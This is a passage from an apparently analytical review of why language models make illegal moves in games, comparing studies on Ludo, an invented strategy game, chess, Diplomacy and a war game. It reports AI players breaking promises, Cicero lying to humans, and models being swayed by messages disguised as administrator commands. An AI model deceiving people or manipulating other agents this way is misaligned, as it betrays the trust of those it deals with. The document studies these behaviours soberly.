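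Jain and Kumar report invalid-answer rates for 11 categories, with 40 positions in each. Across these categories, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave invalid answers less than 1% of the time, Qwen-Plus 4%, Llama 4 Scout 8%, Gemma 3 12B 10% and Qwen2.5-7B 39%. These figures count any answer that was not a legal move, including unreadable ones. The study is from 2026, but these are older or smaller models.

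Almost all of Qwen-Plus's errors came in positions where the roll would carry a piece past its final square. A Ludo piece must land exactly on that square, so a player with a piece two squares from the end cannot move it after rolling a four. Qwen-Plus gave an invalid answer in 43% of these positions, or about 17 of 40. It made only one other error, in the category where its own pieces block each other. The prompt stated the overshoot rule and gave the number of the final square. The model could check the move with a single addition, and nothing about the position was hidden.

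A preference for bringing pieces home could also cause this error, which would make it a form of overreaching. When Qwen-Plus could either bring a piece home or capture an opponent's, it brought the piece home 80% of the time. But Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 88% of the time and made no errors on the overshoot positions. The preference therefore isn't enough to cause the error unless the model also fails to check the move.

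A model's error rate can depend on the position. Qwen2.5-7B made no errors in the three categories where the player has rolled a six and can bring out a new piece. Jain and Kumar take this as a sign that simpler decisions are easier for weak models. But a six also makes more answers legal, because pieces can leave the starting area only on that roll. On any other roll, a model that guessed would be wrong half the time if two of its pieces were still waiting to enter. Qwen2.5-7B's error rates in seven of the other eight categories ranged from 50% to 68%, so it may have been doing little better than guessing.

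Making fewer illegal moves did not predict better play. All six models chose the same move as a search program 40% to 46% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, which was unreliable at making legal moves, was at the top of that range. Jain and Kumar also told the models to play aggressively, but they report invalid move rates only for the neutral prompt, so their results don't show whether aggression leads to more illegal moves.

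### Small models in an unfamiliar game

A model may have seen millions of chess games in training. To remove that advantage, Federico Lucca wrote a new game, hexfolk, for *Legal Is Not Good* (November 2026). Two players expand across a small island, capture villages and spend "stars" on units and technology. A player wins by taking the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players see the whole map, and combat involves no chance.

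Lucca tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, in two versions. The "free" version wrote its action as text. The "typed" version was given a numbered list of legal actions and could reply only with a number from it. If a free version gave a malformed or illegal action, the referee ended its turn without allowing a second attempt.

Lucca recorded his predictions before the test games. He expected free models to give invalid actions 10% to 50% of the time, and typed models less than 1%. He expected typed models to beat an opponent that chose legal actions at random, and free models to do about as well as that opponent. He also expected that no language model would beat a simple program that followed a few lines of fixed priorities.

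The free models did far worse than Lucca expected. Llama chose invalid actions in 2,966 of 3,026 decisions and Ministral in 2,983 of 3,032, or 98% each. They lost all their games against the random player and the simple program. In a smaller test on a local computer, all 720 of Llama's decisions were invalid, as were 720 of Qwen2.5 7B's 731.

Many of these 3,000 errors repeated the same mistake. In hexfolk, a city can train a new unit only if no unit is standing there. In early trials, 150 of the free models' 239 illegal moves were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city. The prompt had not mentioned this restriction, so Lucca added it before the test games. The models kept making the mistake, which accounted for 75% of Llama's invalid actions in the test and 43% of Ministral's.

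The referee's penalty probably made models more likely to repeat the error. When a model tries to train a unit in an occupied city, the referee ends the model's turn. The unit blocking the city stays there, so the model faces nearly the same position on its next turn. Lucca used the setting that makes replies as repeatable as possible, so the model is likely to try the same action again. The free models made about 30 decisions in each 30-round game, roughly one failed action per turn. The same models might have had a much lower error rate if the harness had explained the mistake and allowed a retry.

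The typed models could not make an invalid move, but they played very badly. Llama won five games against the random player, lost 37 and drew eight. Ministral won one, lost 47 and drew two. Both lost every game against the simple program. These results refuted Lucca's prediction that the typed models would beat random play.

Lucca looked for the reason in the game logs and found that the two typed models averaged 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, while the random player averaged 2.8. The models left units at home and stars unspent in a game that rewards expansion. Short turns cannot be the whole explanation, because a local copy of Qwen2.5 7B took 2.7 actions per turn and still did not beat the random player. It won 15 games and lost 20, a difference too small to show which was better.

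The order of the list could also explain the poor results. "End turn" always came last, and Llama often picked the first option. Lucca therefore repeated the games against the random player with two local models and a shuffled list. Llama's win rate rose from 4% to 18%, while Qwen's fell from 30% to 22%. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and both models still lost more games than they won. Both also ended their turns more often when "End turn" was no longer always last.

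Restricting a player to legal moves does not itself make it weak. Lucca also tested two "decision models", which rank a set of options instead of writing text. They too could choose only legal moves, and they beat the random player 40 games to nine and 50 to none. One of them won 20 of its 50 games against the simple program.

The typed results help explain the free models' 98%. When the models could choose only legal moves, two of them did worse than random choice. If they had understood the game and broken its rules to gain an advantage, they should have played competently under that restriction. The result is strong evidence of weak command of the game, although it applies only to small models and one game.

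### Why these rates do not form one ranking

The same model can perform very differently from one study to another. When given a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 chose a legal move in all 1,000 of Liu and colleagues' positions. In Kolasani and colleagues' study, it could request the list but had to use the commands correctly, and it lost 58% of its 31 games through wrong replies or too many steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an invalid rate below 1% in Ludo without a list, but made 22 illegal moves per 100 turns in tic-tac-toe even with a list.

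The studies also count different things, as the table shows.

| Source | What the main figure counts | Help with legal moves | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | Unreadable replies and illegal moves, separately, per 1,000 moves | List on request | Retry, with an error message |
| Yao and colleagues | Illegal moves per turn, and games lost to them | List at every turn | Up to ten attempts |
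| Liu and colleagues | Positions answered with a legal move | With and without a list | No further attempt: one reply per position |
| Jain and Kumar | Positions answered with an invalid action | None | Random legal move substituted |
| *Legal Is Not Good* | Decisions that are malformed or illegal | None for free models, legal options only for typed models | Turn ends |

These figures would not be comparable even as percentages, because the harnesses handle errors so differently. The test positions also differ, because Jain and Kumar built theirs to test particular rules, while Liu and colleagues took theirs from played games. Comparisons within a study are safer, since the models face the same prompt and penalty.

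Weak rule-following is the explanation with the most support in these studies. Models had the rule available but did not apply it reliably when choosing a move. Qwen-Plus broke a rule stated in its prompt, in positions it could see in full, and the free models in hexfolk repeated a forbidden action after Lucca had added the rule against it. DeepSeek-R1 could list a piece's legal moves almost perfectly but still chose invalid ones. Poor belief tracking adds errors when the model has to reconstruct the board. Trouble with the reply format adds many more, which can be mistaken for broken rules when all errors are counted together.

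In these games, the rules engine rejected illegal moves, and the models could not use the game's files or a hidden chess engine to cheat. The results therefore don't show how the same models would behave if they could gain by breaking a rule, but they do show that a model can reach a very high error rate without any motive. In Diplomacy, where a motive is possible, this makes a high rate of illegal orders weak evidence of intent unless the errors also serve the player's interests.

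## Diplomacy: rejected orders, aggressive prompts and broken promises

Diplomacy gives players reasons to lie and occasionally a reason to fake a mistake, so illegal orders are harder to interpret than illegal moves in chess. Seven players control the great powers of early twentieth-century Europe and move armies and fleets around a map of 75 provinces. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Before each round of moves the players negotiate, and talks between two players are private (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*). All players then submit their orders secretly and at the same time.

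Every unit has a strength of one, so a lone army cannot dislodge a unit that holds its position. It needs support from a second unit, which stays where it is and adds one to the strength of the attack. The supporting unit must be able to enter the province under attack. *DipLLM* (2025) gives the example of a unit in Marseilles that supports an advance from Paris into Burgundy. An army in Silesia, which borders Warsaw, can support an attack from Galicia on Warsaw, but an army in Rumania cannot. Players may support each other's units, and much of the negotiation consists of asking for this help.

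A legal order can still fail, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean a high rate of illegal moves. An attack may meet a force of equal strength, or an enemy may attack the supporting unit and cancel its support. A support order can also be void, meaning legal but without effect, for example because the ally moved somewhere else. In Duffy and colleagues' matches, only about half of the orders to support an attack succeeded.

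### How often the engine rejected an order

The AI Diplomacy project first reached the public as a live stream. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the launch page from June 2025, describes OpenAI's o3 scheming against other models and Anthropic's Claude often choosing peace over victory. The later paper, which also appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds measurements from a benchmark in which each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended by the in-game year 1925 at the latest, and each set of moves followed three rounds of negotiation.

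The rules engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders, depending on the model. Duffy and colleagues call these rates quite high but expected, since nobody had trained the models to play Diplomacy.

The paper doesn't specify whether rejections were counted before or after retries. If the count includes first attempts, many of the rejected orders may never have affected the game. If it includes only orders still rejected after a retry, the models made more mistakes than the figure suggests. With one retry and independent errors, a final rate of 14% would mean that 37% of first attempts were illegal, because 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14. Errors tend to repeat, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be well above 14%. The count may also include some orders rejected for faulty notation.

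The prompt's list of legal moves was incomplete, which makes the rates less surprising. The main text describes the list as covering all legal moves, but according to the order prompt in the appendix, it omits supports for other powers' units. A model needs these orders to keep a promise of support, and it has to work them out from the map. The harness's description of each unit does show which foreign units could support it, so a player who asks for support can see the possibilities more easily than the player who has to write the order.

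Most models also submitted more invalid orders per turn as they gained units, which is what we would expect if the error rate per order were constant. For o3 and o3-pro the number hardly rose, so their error rate per order must have been very low or have fallen as they gained units. This matters for any comparison with aggression, because a model that attacks successfully gains units and will then submit more illegal orders in total even if its error rate per order stays the same.

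The way the harness describes the board can affect whether models follow the rules. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) recalls that an earlier version listed every territory, unit and possible move, and that the lists grew longer each turn. The models took random actions, many of which broke basic rules. The team then replaced the lists with a plain-text summary of who controlled what, which territories were connected and which moves mattered. Duffy gives no error rates for either version, but blames the errors on poor context rather than the models' intentions.

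### What the aggressive prompts changed

Many models, especially small ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. To get them to attack, Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. The table shows the effect on Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model.

| Prompt | Main change | Hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Short general instructions | 58.9% |
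| V1 | Ranks actions, with support for the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
| V2 | Calls nearly every hold a waste and says that failed attacks still help | 40.8% |
| V3 | Equates holding with losing, asks for capture targets and adds examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Under the V3 prompt, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. Move orders succeeded more often with each successive prompt version for all the models tested, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18% more often under V3. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with V3 and three of ten with the baseline prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 2% of such experiments.

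The models' attacks succeeded more often with the aggressive prompts. This doesn't show whether the models also gave more illegal orders, because Duffy and colleagues report success rates for these prompts, not illegal-order rates, and both can rise together. Suppose a model orders 100 attacks, of which five are illegal, 45 are legal but fail and 50 succeed. With a new prompt, ten are illegal, 30 are legal but fail and 60 succeed. Its success rate has risen from 50% to 60%, while its illegal-order rate has doubled.

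We can roughly estimate the increase to look for using the earlier illustration's error rates of 2% for holds and about 8% for ordinary moves. If we treat all of Mistral-Small's other orders as ordinary moves, the change in its share of holds would raise its illegal-move rate from 4.4% to 6.4%. The rate could rise that much even if its attacks succeeded more often.

The harness replaces an illegal order with a hold if retries fail, so a count of holds in the final orders would also include some attempted attacks that were illegal. Part of the fall in holds from 58.9% to 24.1% could therefore come from fewer illegal orders rather than a greater willingness to attack. But rejections were too rare to explain most of the 35-point drop, unless Mistral-Small's error rate under the baseline prompt was far above the benchmark's range.

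The prompts also differed in several ways at once. V3 used aggressive language, but it also asked for concrete targets and showed the model how to write a support order. A careful test would use neutral and aggressive wording, each with and without the examples, and count illegal orders by type. The existing results show that a prompt can make a model attack more without making its attacks less successful, but they don't show whether aggressive wording affects the number of illegal orders.

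### Shorter prompts and repeated lists

In a separate set of experiments, Duffy and colleagues varied the information in the prompt and omitted the instructions to attack. They took one moment from a game, gave Devstral-Small control of every power and replayed that turn many times with different prompts. This method uses about one-eightieth of the tokens (the small units of text that models process) needed to play whole games.

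Three changes made the orders succeed more often. One was to repeat the possible moves in a short list at the end of the longer strategic description. The model already had this information, so the improvement suggests that it had trouble finding or using it in a long prompt. This resembles the chess results, where models that knew the rules still failed to apply them when they chose a move.

Removing the record of past orders also helped. Duffy and colleagues tried this because earlier orders seemed to influence the models. A model that copies an old order could easily break the rules, since an order for an army in Vienna is illegal once the army has moved to Budapest. Such a model would be failing to keep track of the position even though the prompt shows the current one.

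The remaining change added an explanation of support orders and 12 examples. Oddly, it mostly improved ordinary moves and did little to help support orders succeed. V3 also included extra support examples, so they may explain some of the improvement in moves that appeared alongside the aggressive language. This result comes from one model and one position, but it is a good reason not to credit the aggressive language with that improvement.

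The three changes worked best together. Their effect was also measured by success rather than legality, but Duffy and colleagues describe support orders as "frequently invalid" when models use them. They also report that success falls as the prompt gets longer. Like the improvements from a legal-move list in chess, these results fit weak rule-following and poor belief tracking much better than deliberate rule-breaking.

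### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games for each of four models playing France. They used two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judges. One found promises, and the other checked them against the next orders. When there were several candidates, the researchers kept the one that the first judge identified with the highest confidence. The table shows how often each type of promise was broken.

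| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Defence covers non-aggression pacts and promises of protection, neutrality means staying out of a conflict, and offence means a joint attack. Across all promises, the mean rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. These two models had similar benchmark scores, 39.5 and 40.6, on a scale that combines years survived, supply centres and a bonus for an early win. Breaking more promises wasn't necessary for a good score against these opponents.

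An aggressive tone did not reliably predict broken promises either. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 wrote more aggressive messages than Gemini-2.5-Flash and Mistral-Small. But Mistral-Small broke slightly more of its promises than Qwen3 (about 46% versus about 44%) if we weight the rates in the table by how often each model made each type of promise.

The rates depend on a broad definition of a promise. GPT-4o was instructed to count "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, and to include conditional offers such as "If you..., then I...". A player who suggests attacking Belgium, gets no reply and then does something else may therefore be counted as breaking a promise. The support category covers promises to back another player's diplomatic position as well as promises of a support order.

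GPT-4o's judgements were only moderately consistent. Duffy and colleagues had three copies with different randomness settings judge the same 50 messages, and the copies agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.5. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of the messages, since (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Because all three judges were the same model, they could agree while making the same mistake, such as systematically misreading support orders.

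In *It Takes Two to Lie*, a study of human Diplomacy players, senders recorded their intent by marking whether each message was truthful as they wrote it. Similarly, Duffy and colleagues' harness prompts the model after each negotiation for a private summary that includes the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. Comparing these summaries with the submitted orders would help separate planned betrayals from mistakes, but the paper's broken-promise rates don't use the summaries.

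The summary can also cause broken promises. According to the prompt, the model will not see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so the summary has to include anything important. A model that leaves out a commitment may lose track of it. The judge would then see a broken promise, even though the model had neither lied nor given an illegal order.

### How an illegal order becomes a betrayal

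The judge's instructions contain a slot for the sender's "subsequent actions". The paper describes these as the next set of orders but doesn't say whether that means the orders the model submitted or the final set, after the engine had rejected some and the harness had replaced them. The table shows why the distinction matters.

| What the model did | Order it submitted | Order that took effect | Verdict on submitted order | Verdict on final order |
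|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised support, then decided against it | Hold | Hold | Broken | Broken |
| Tried to give the promised support but got the order wrong | Illegal support | Hold | Probably kept | Broken |
| Promised peace, then tried an impossible attack | Illegal attack | Hold | Broken | Kept |
| Gave the promised support, but an enemy cancelled it | Legal support | Legal support | Kept | Kept, unless the judge looks at the result |

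If the judge sees only the final orders, a promise of support appears kept only when the model meant to keep it and the engine accepted the order. Let k be the share of promises that the model means to keep, and q the share of the orders meant to keep them that the engine rejects. The measured broken-promise rate is then

1 − k(1 − q).

Suppose the measured rate is 70%, roughly the level for support promises, and q is 30%. Then k is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%, so the model meant to break about 57% of its promises. The other 13 percentage points are mistakes. If q were 10%, the model would have meant to break about 67%, and the correction would hardly matter. If the judge sees the submitted orders, it may recognise an illegal support as an attempt to help, in which case this correction isn't needed.

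Duffy and colleagues don't report q, the rejection rate, for promised supports. The overall rate of 6% to 14% is probably too low an estimate, because it includes holds, which are very hard to get wrong, and because the list of legal moves omits supports for other powers. But illegal orders are unlikely to explain all the broken promises. If the models had meant to keep every promise, the engine would have had to reject 66% to 76% of the promised supports.

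Illegal orders have the opposite effect on promises to stay out of a conflict, because a rejected attack becomes a hold, so the promise looks kept. The measured rate of broken promises is therefore (1 − k)(1 − q). If q is 10%, Qwen3's measured rate of 25.3% would mean that it intended to break 28.1% of these promises.

So errors make support promises look less sincere than they are, and neutrality promises more sincere. For all four models, support promises do look less sincere than neutrality promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, since they make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. Illegal orders could produce some of this gap even if the models had no such understanding.

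They could produce all of it only if they were very common. If a model is equally sincere about support and neutrality, and q is the same for both, the share of support promises it kept is k(1 − q) and the share of neutrality promises it broke is (1 − k)(1 − q). These add up to 1 − q. For Kimi-K2 the sum is 28.2% + 29.9% = 58.1%, so q would have to be about 42%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, q would have to be about 55%.

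Passive play is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. A unit that holds keeps a promise of peace but breaks a promise of support. Under the baseline prompt, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds, so it would have kept a much larger share of its peace promises than of its support promises even if it had ignored them all.

Differences between models are more informative than differences between types of promise. All four models broke between 66% and 76% of their support promises, but they varied much more on defence, where Kimi-K2 broke 49% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 19%. A rejected order usually cannot break a non-aggression pact, because the unit stays where it is, so illegal orders cannot explain much of the difference between these two models. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, and every model often broke those promises. If Gemini-2.5-Flash had made the same mix of promises as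 Kimi-K2 but broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 40% of them, still 11 points less than Kimi-K2.

These data can't establish whether models that submit more illegal orders also break more promises. Duffy and colleagues chart each benchmarked model's rejection rate but do not compare it with the broken-promise rate, which they tracked for only four models. With so few, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. Duffy and colleagues have released their code and match data, so a better approach would be to check, for each promise of support, whether the model submitted an illegal order.

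### A promise that no one could keep

A game from May 2025 contains a likely example of the problem. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), an automated report from the project's files, lists 228 notable moments, including 84 betrayals. In one of the highest-scoring betrayals, in autumn 1908, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing Italy, had repeatedly promised o3, playing Germany, that Italy's army in Rumania would support a German attack from Galicia on Warsaw. The army held instead, and the attack failed.

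Rumania doesn't border Warsaw, so the promised support was illegal. Claude may have submitted the order anyway, in which case the harness would have replaced it with a hold. Or it may have noticed the problem and held, or decided not to help. Whatever Claude did, Germany could not have received the support. The report rated the moment 10 out of 10 as a betrayal and attributed the failed attack to the missing Italian support.

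A year later, Italy promised the same impossible support and held again. The report scored this at 10 out of 10 too, as a case of playing both sides. There was some independent evidence for that reading, because Italy had also talked to Turkey about working together against Germany, but the hold adds nothing to it. If Italy had known that the support was impossible, the promise would have been a clever deception, like the mistakes that human players fake. But o3 had an interest in the attack and apparently didn't notice the error either, so both models more likely misread the map.

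This does not explain other betrayals in the same game. In the spring of 1912, o3 told both Italy and Russia that its army in Galicia would withdraw to Silesia, but ordered it to Budapest and captured a supply centre. Two years later, o3 promised that one of its armies would support a Russian move from Warsaw to Ukraine, then used that army to take Warsaw. Both orders were legal, since an illegal order would have left the army where it was, and both helped o3, which went on to win the game.

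Duffy and colleagues describe a similar case with Kimi-K2 playing France. It threatened to invade Italy unless Italy moved two armies away from the border. Italy complied fully, but France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908. Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary that moving from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare further expansion. This is good evidence that the breach was deliberate, although the diary entry doesn't show whether Kimi-K2 already planned to break the agreement when making it.

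In a match log, a legal order that directly contradicts a promise and gains territory is much stronger evidence of betrayal than a hold in place of promised support. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* puts both in the same category. It also gives a top score to an Italian attack on Austria, although it acknowledges that the messages contain no explicit promise, only a reference to a former alliance.

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether lies work when a model is instructed to lie. They put Turkey in a position where all six other powers, each played by Mistral-Small, considered it an enemy. Turkey then had one round of negotiation, with no orders, to improve its relations using a method the experimenters chose. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and messages disguised as commands from an administrator succeeded 31% of the time. Lies and apologies did better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

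### Cicero

Lying is easier to distinguish from illegal orders in Cicero, which Meta built in 2022. Cicero combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planning algorithm. The planner chose the orders and the language model wrote the messages, so a language model error could not produce an illegal order. If Cicero broke a promise, the cause was therefore not a notation error in an order meant to keep it.

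Meta reports that Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous human players, scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Meta's researchers trained the system on a "truthful" subset of human games and taught it to write messages that matched its planned moves. They described it as "largely honest and helpful", and a stronger claim at the time was that it would never intentionally backstab its allies.

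The 2023 survey *AI Deception* disputes this with examples from Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. *AI Deception* calls this premeditated because Cicero made the plan with Germany before reassuring England. In another exchange, Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

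Cicero also attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These cases are not equally strong evidence of deception. An attack after a non-aggression agreement may reflect a change of plan, since the planner could find a better move after Cicero had sent an honest message. The survey acknowledges this and relies on the North Sea case to show that Cicero did more than change its mind. A mistake is possible there too, because the language model could have written a reassurance that did not match the plan, without affecting the order itself. But the false message helped an attack that Cicero had already agreed to, which makes an accident a less convincing explanation. The girlfriend remark was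 plainly false, but training the model to write messages that match its planned moves would do little to prevent lies about anything else.

A few transcripts are enough to refute the claim that Cicero never backstabs, but not to measure how often it lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran new games between Cicero and humans for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They compared players' messages with their moves and asked players to mark messages they thought were lies. According to USC Viterbi's summary, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), the study covered 24 games and more than 27,000 messages. Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. Humans lied to it more once they had recognised it as an AI.

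Wongkamjan and colleagues then restricted Cicero to sending basic strategic information in some games and no messages at all in others. It won about as well as before, so its strength came mostly from its choice of moves. This undercuts the survey's description of Cicero as an "expert liar" whose deception helped it to an overwhelming victory, at least as an explanation of its general success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Cicero's messages as matching its plans, although Cicero sometimes withheld messages or left information out.

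Cicero seems to have deceived other players in some games, but less often than humans did and without depending on deception to win. It did so while a planner was choosing its orders, so a model can break promises even when it has no difficulty following the rules.

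## Match logs that record both messages and illegal moves

Each turn's log in Ricci's war game holds a model's message alongside its actions, including any that the engine rejected. This allows the comparison that Duffy and colleagues did not make. The study, from June 2026, covers 15 models, 54 matches and 5,258 actions. The prompt contained the rules and no instruction to bluff or hide anything. Its only strategic advice was two phrases that recommended early scouting and pushing forward with tanks.

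An agent trying to cheat would gain little from an illegal action in this game, because the engine discards the action and the opponent never learns of it. Most illegal actions are therefore likely to be mistakes or overreaching.

### What the engine rejected

The engine rejected 295 actions, or 5.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.1% for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 8.6% for Grok 4.3, but these are based on few errors. Players averaged about 49 actions per match, so Gemini Pro 3.1 made roughly three illegal actions in its five matches and Grok 4.3 made about 17 in its four.

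The overall rate may be slightly too high. Ricci's 5,258 actions include 829 attacks, all of which destroyed or damaged a target, but the engine also rejected about 25 attacks, so the total may leave out rejected actions. If it does, adding the 295 rejected actions raises the total to 5,553 and lowers the rate to 5.3%.

Ricci counts malformed replies separately from illegal actions. Grok 4.3 never sent unreadable JSON but had the highest illegal-action rate. Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi 2.6 each sent 24 malformed replies and also had high illegal-action rates, of 7.0% and 8.0%.

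| Reason for rejection | Count | Share | Ricci's "fog/state" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square not in the player's field of view | 101 | 34% | Yes |
| Unit not found or not owned | 55 | 19% | Yes |
| Square already has a building | 35 | 12% | No |
| Move too long | 22 | 7% | No |
| No valid enemy target on the square | 14 | 5% | Yes |
| Unknown action type | 14 | 5% | No |
| Ground unit ordered onto a building | 13 | 4% | No |
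| Target out of range or line of sight blocked | 11 | 4% | No |
| Destination occupied | 11 | 4% | No |
| No path over the ground | 9 | 3% | No |
| Not enough credits | 3 | 1% | No |
| Other | 7 | 2% | No |

Building orders were rejected disproportionately often. According to the engine's published pseudocode, the field-of-view check applies to building orders, and an order refused because the square already has a building must also be a building order. These two reasons account for 136 rejections, nearly half the total, although building makes up only about 16% of actions. Roughly one building order in seven failed for one of these reasons. A model that builds often, especially far from its base, will therefore have a higher illegal-action rate than an equally careful model that mostly produces units.

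### Belief tracking or rule-following

The three reasons in Ricci's fog and state group account for 170 rejections, or 58%. In each case, the model seems to have acted on an outdated or imaginary picture of the board. It tried to build where it could not see, gave orders to a unit that did not exist, or fired at an enemy that was no longer there. Ricci concludes that the illegal-action rate measures belief tracking more than the ability to follow instructions.

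However, building on an unseen square also breaks a rule that the prompt states plainly. A player needs no hidden information to work out whether a square is in view, because the prompt gives the position and sight range of each of its units and buildings. A drone in column 5 sees three squares in every direction, so its view ends at column 8. If the model orders a mine in column 9 and has no other unit or building that can see that square, it has failed to do a simple calculation or ignored the result.

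The prompt also lists deposits that the player has scouted on the enemy's side and marks whether each is currently visible. A model that orders a mine on a deposit marked as out of view may have the right location, but it wrongly treats an earlier sighting of the square as sufficient.

The "unit not found" errors are also ambiguous. Fog never hides a player's own units, and the prompt lists them every turn, so the model is unlikely to be relying on an outdated view of the board. Some of these errors may come from guessing the identifiers of new units. A tank can move in the turn it is produced, but the prompt's unit list doesn't yet include its identifier, so a model that produces and moves a tank in the same reply has to guess it. A wrong guess would probably be recorded as "unit not found".

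Some errors outside the group could involve hidden pieces. A tank cannot enter a square that contains a building or another ground unit. If the engine applies this rule to pieces hidden by fog, a move could be refused because the player mistook an occupied square for an empty one. The refusal would also reveal that something is there, as an umpire's refusal does in Kriegspiel. At most 33 rejections, those for entering a building's square, an occupied destination or a blocked path, could have revealed a hidden piece this way. Deliberate probing therefore cannot explain many of the illegal actions.

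So 58% is the share of errors that involved visibility or missing pieces. The share caused by false beliefs could be lower or higher. Models also make many illegal moves even when they can see the whole board, so some of Ricci's errors would probably have occurred without fog.

Experiments that measure a model's beliefs separately from its actions show that a model can attempt an impossible action without holding a wrong belief. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a maze described in text. The model could see the whole maze, and if it tried to walk into a wall it stayed where it was. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway, though these examples don't show how common the problem is.

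Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action under its own beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning before acting cut this loss from 0.47 to 0.27 on their scale, even though the model's estimated beliefs about its position in the maze became less certain. If the same happens in war games, a model could have a low illegal-action rate without tracking the board well.

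*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found failures in both beliefs and actions in games with hidden information. The researchers trained simple programs to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity. In four of five tests, these readings were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. Acting optimally on the readings would have improved the model's payoff in about 95% of games, so the models often failed to use information in their internal activity.

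*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found the opposite problem in some models playing card games. Their stated beliefs moved only 16% to 29% of the way from an even guess to the probabilities that optimal play implies. But the actions of the Qwen and Mistral models fitted their stated beliefs when those actions responded to the state of the game, so the beliefs were at fault in those cases. None of these studies tested Ricci's models in fog, so they can't show how his 170 cases divide between the two kinds of failure, but both are plausible.

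### Illegal actions and winning

Across the 15 models, those with higher illegal-action rates tended to score fewer points per match (r = −0.35). If there were no real link, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 20% of the time (p = 0.20). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.73 to +0.17, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong negative link to a weak positive one.

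Ricci calls the result exploratory for this reason and because he tested five possible correlates of winning. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models also faced different opponents, played between three and 15 matches each, and did not replay matches with the sides swapped. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches with an illegal-action rate of 5.6%, the same as the overall rate. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate but won only two of its five matches.

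A larger sample of models would help, but perhaps not enough. The 2013 simulation study *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* found that a sample should typically approach 250 before a correlation becomes stable. There may never be 250 sufficiently different language models to compare. Even a stable correlation would not show that illegal actions cause defeats. A losing player has fewer scouts and a smaller field of view, which could lead to more illegal actions.

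### Threats in the last four turns

Ricci measured bluffing with a program that counted a message as a threat or boast if it contained any string from a list that included "surrender", "crush", "nuclear", "launch" and "you will". In the last four turns of matches that ended in a nuclear strike or military conquest, the program flagged 47 of 168 messages from losers (28%) and 46 of 168 from winners (27%).

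The method is easy to reproduce, but it checks vocabulary, not whether a message is true. The list includes "roll" and "end this", and the program matches them even inside other words. "We are controlling the centre and will defend this passage" therefore contains two matches but no threat. The program also counts a player that warns of a launch and then launches, although that player told the truth.

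Ricci calls the losers' threats "genuine emergent deception", meaning that the models bluffed without instructions to do so. This is hard to accept as a general description, because winners used the same vocabulary almost as often and many of their threats were probably sincere. If losing led models to bluff, we would expect losers to make more threats than winners. The data show no such increase, though 168 messages on each side are too few to rule out a difference of up to about ten percentage points.

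Many losers may also not have known that they were losing. A nuclear strike ended 46 of the 54 matches, and the bomb lands at the end of the turn without warning. A player with a finished silo and 20 of the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch could threaten one sincerely, unaware that its rival was about to launch first.

Overconfidence could have the same effect. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their chance of winning after each round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance above 75%. Average confidence rose from 72.9% at the start to 83% by the last round. These were older models, and they were debating rather than playing a strategy game, but the result shows that a losing model's boast can match its private estimate of its chances.

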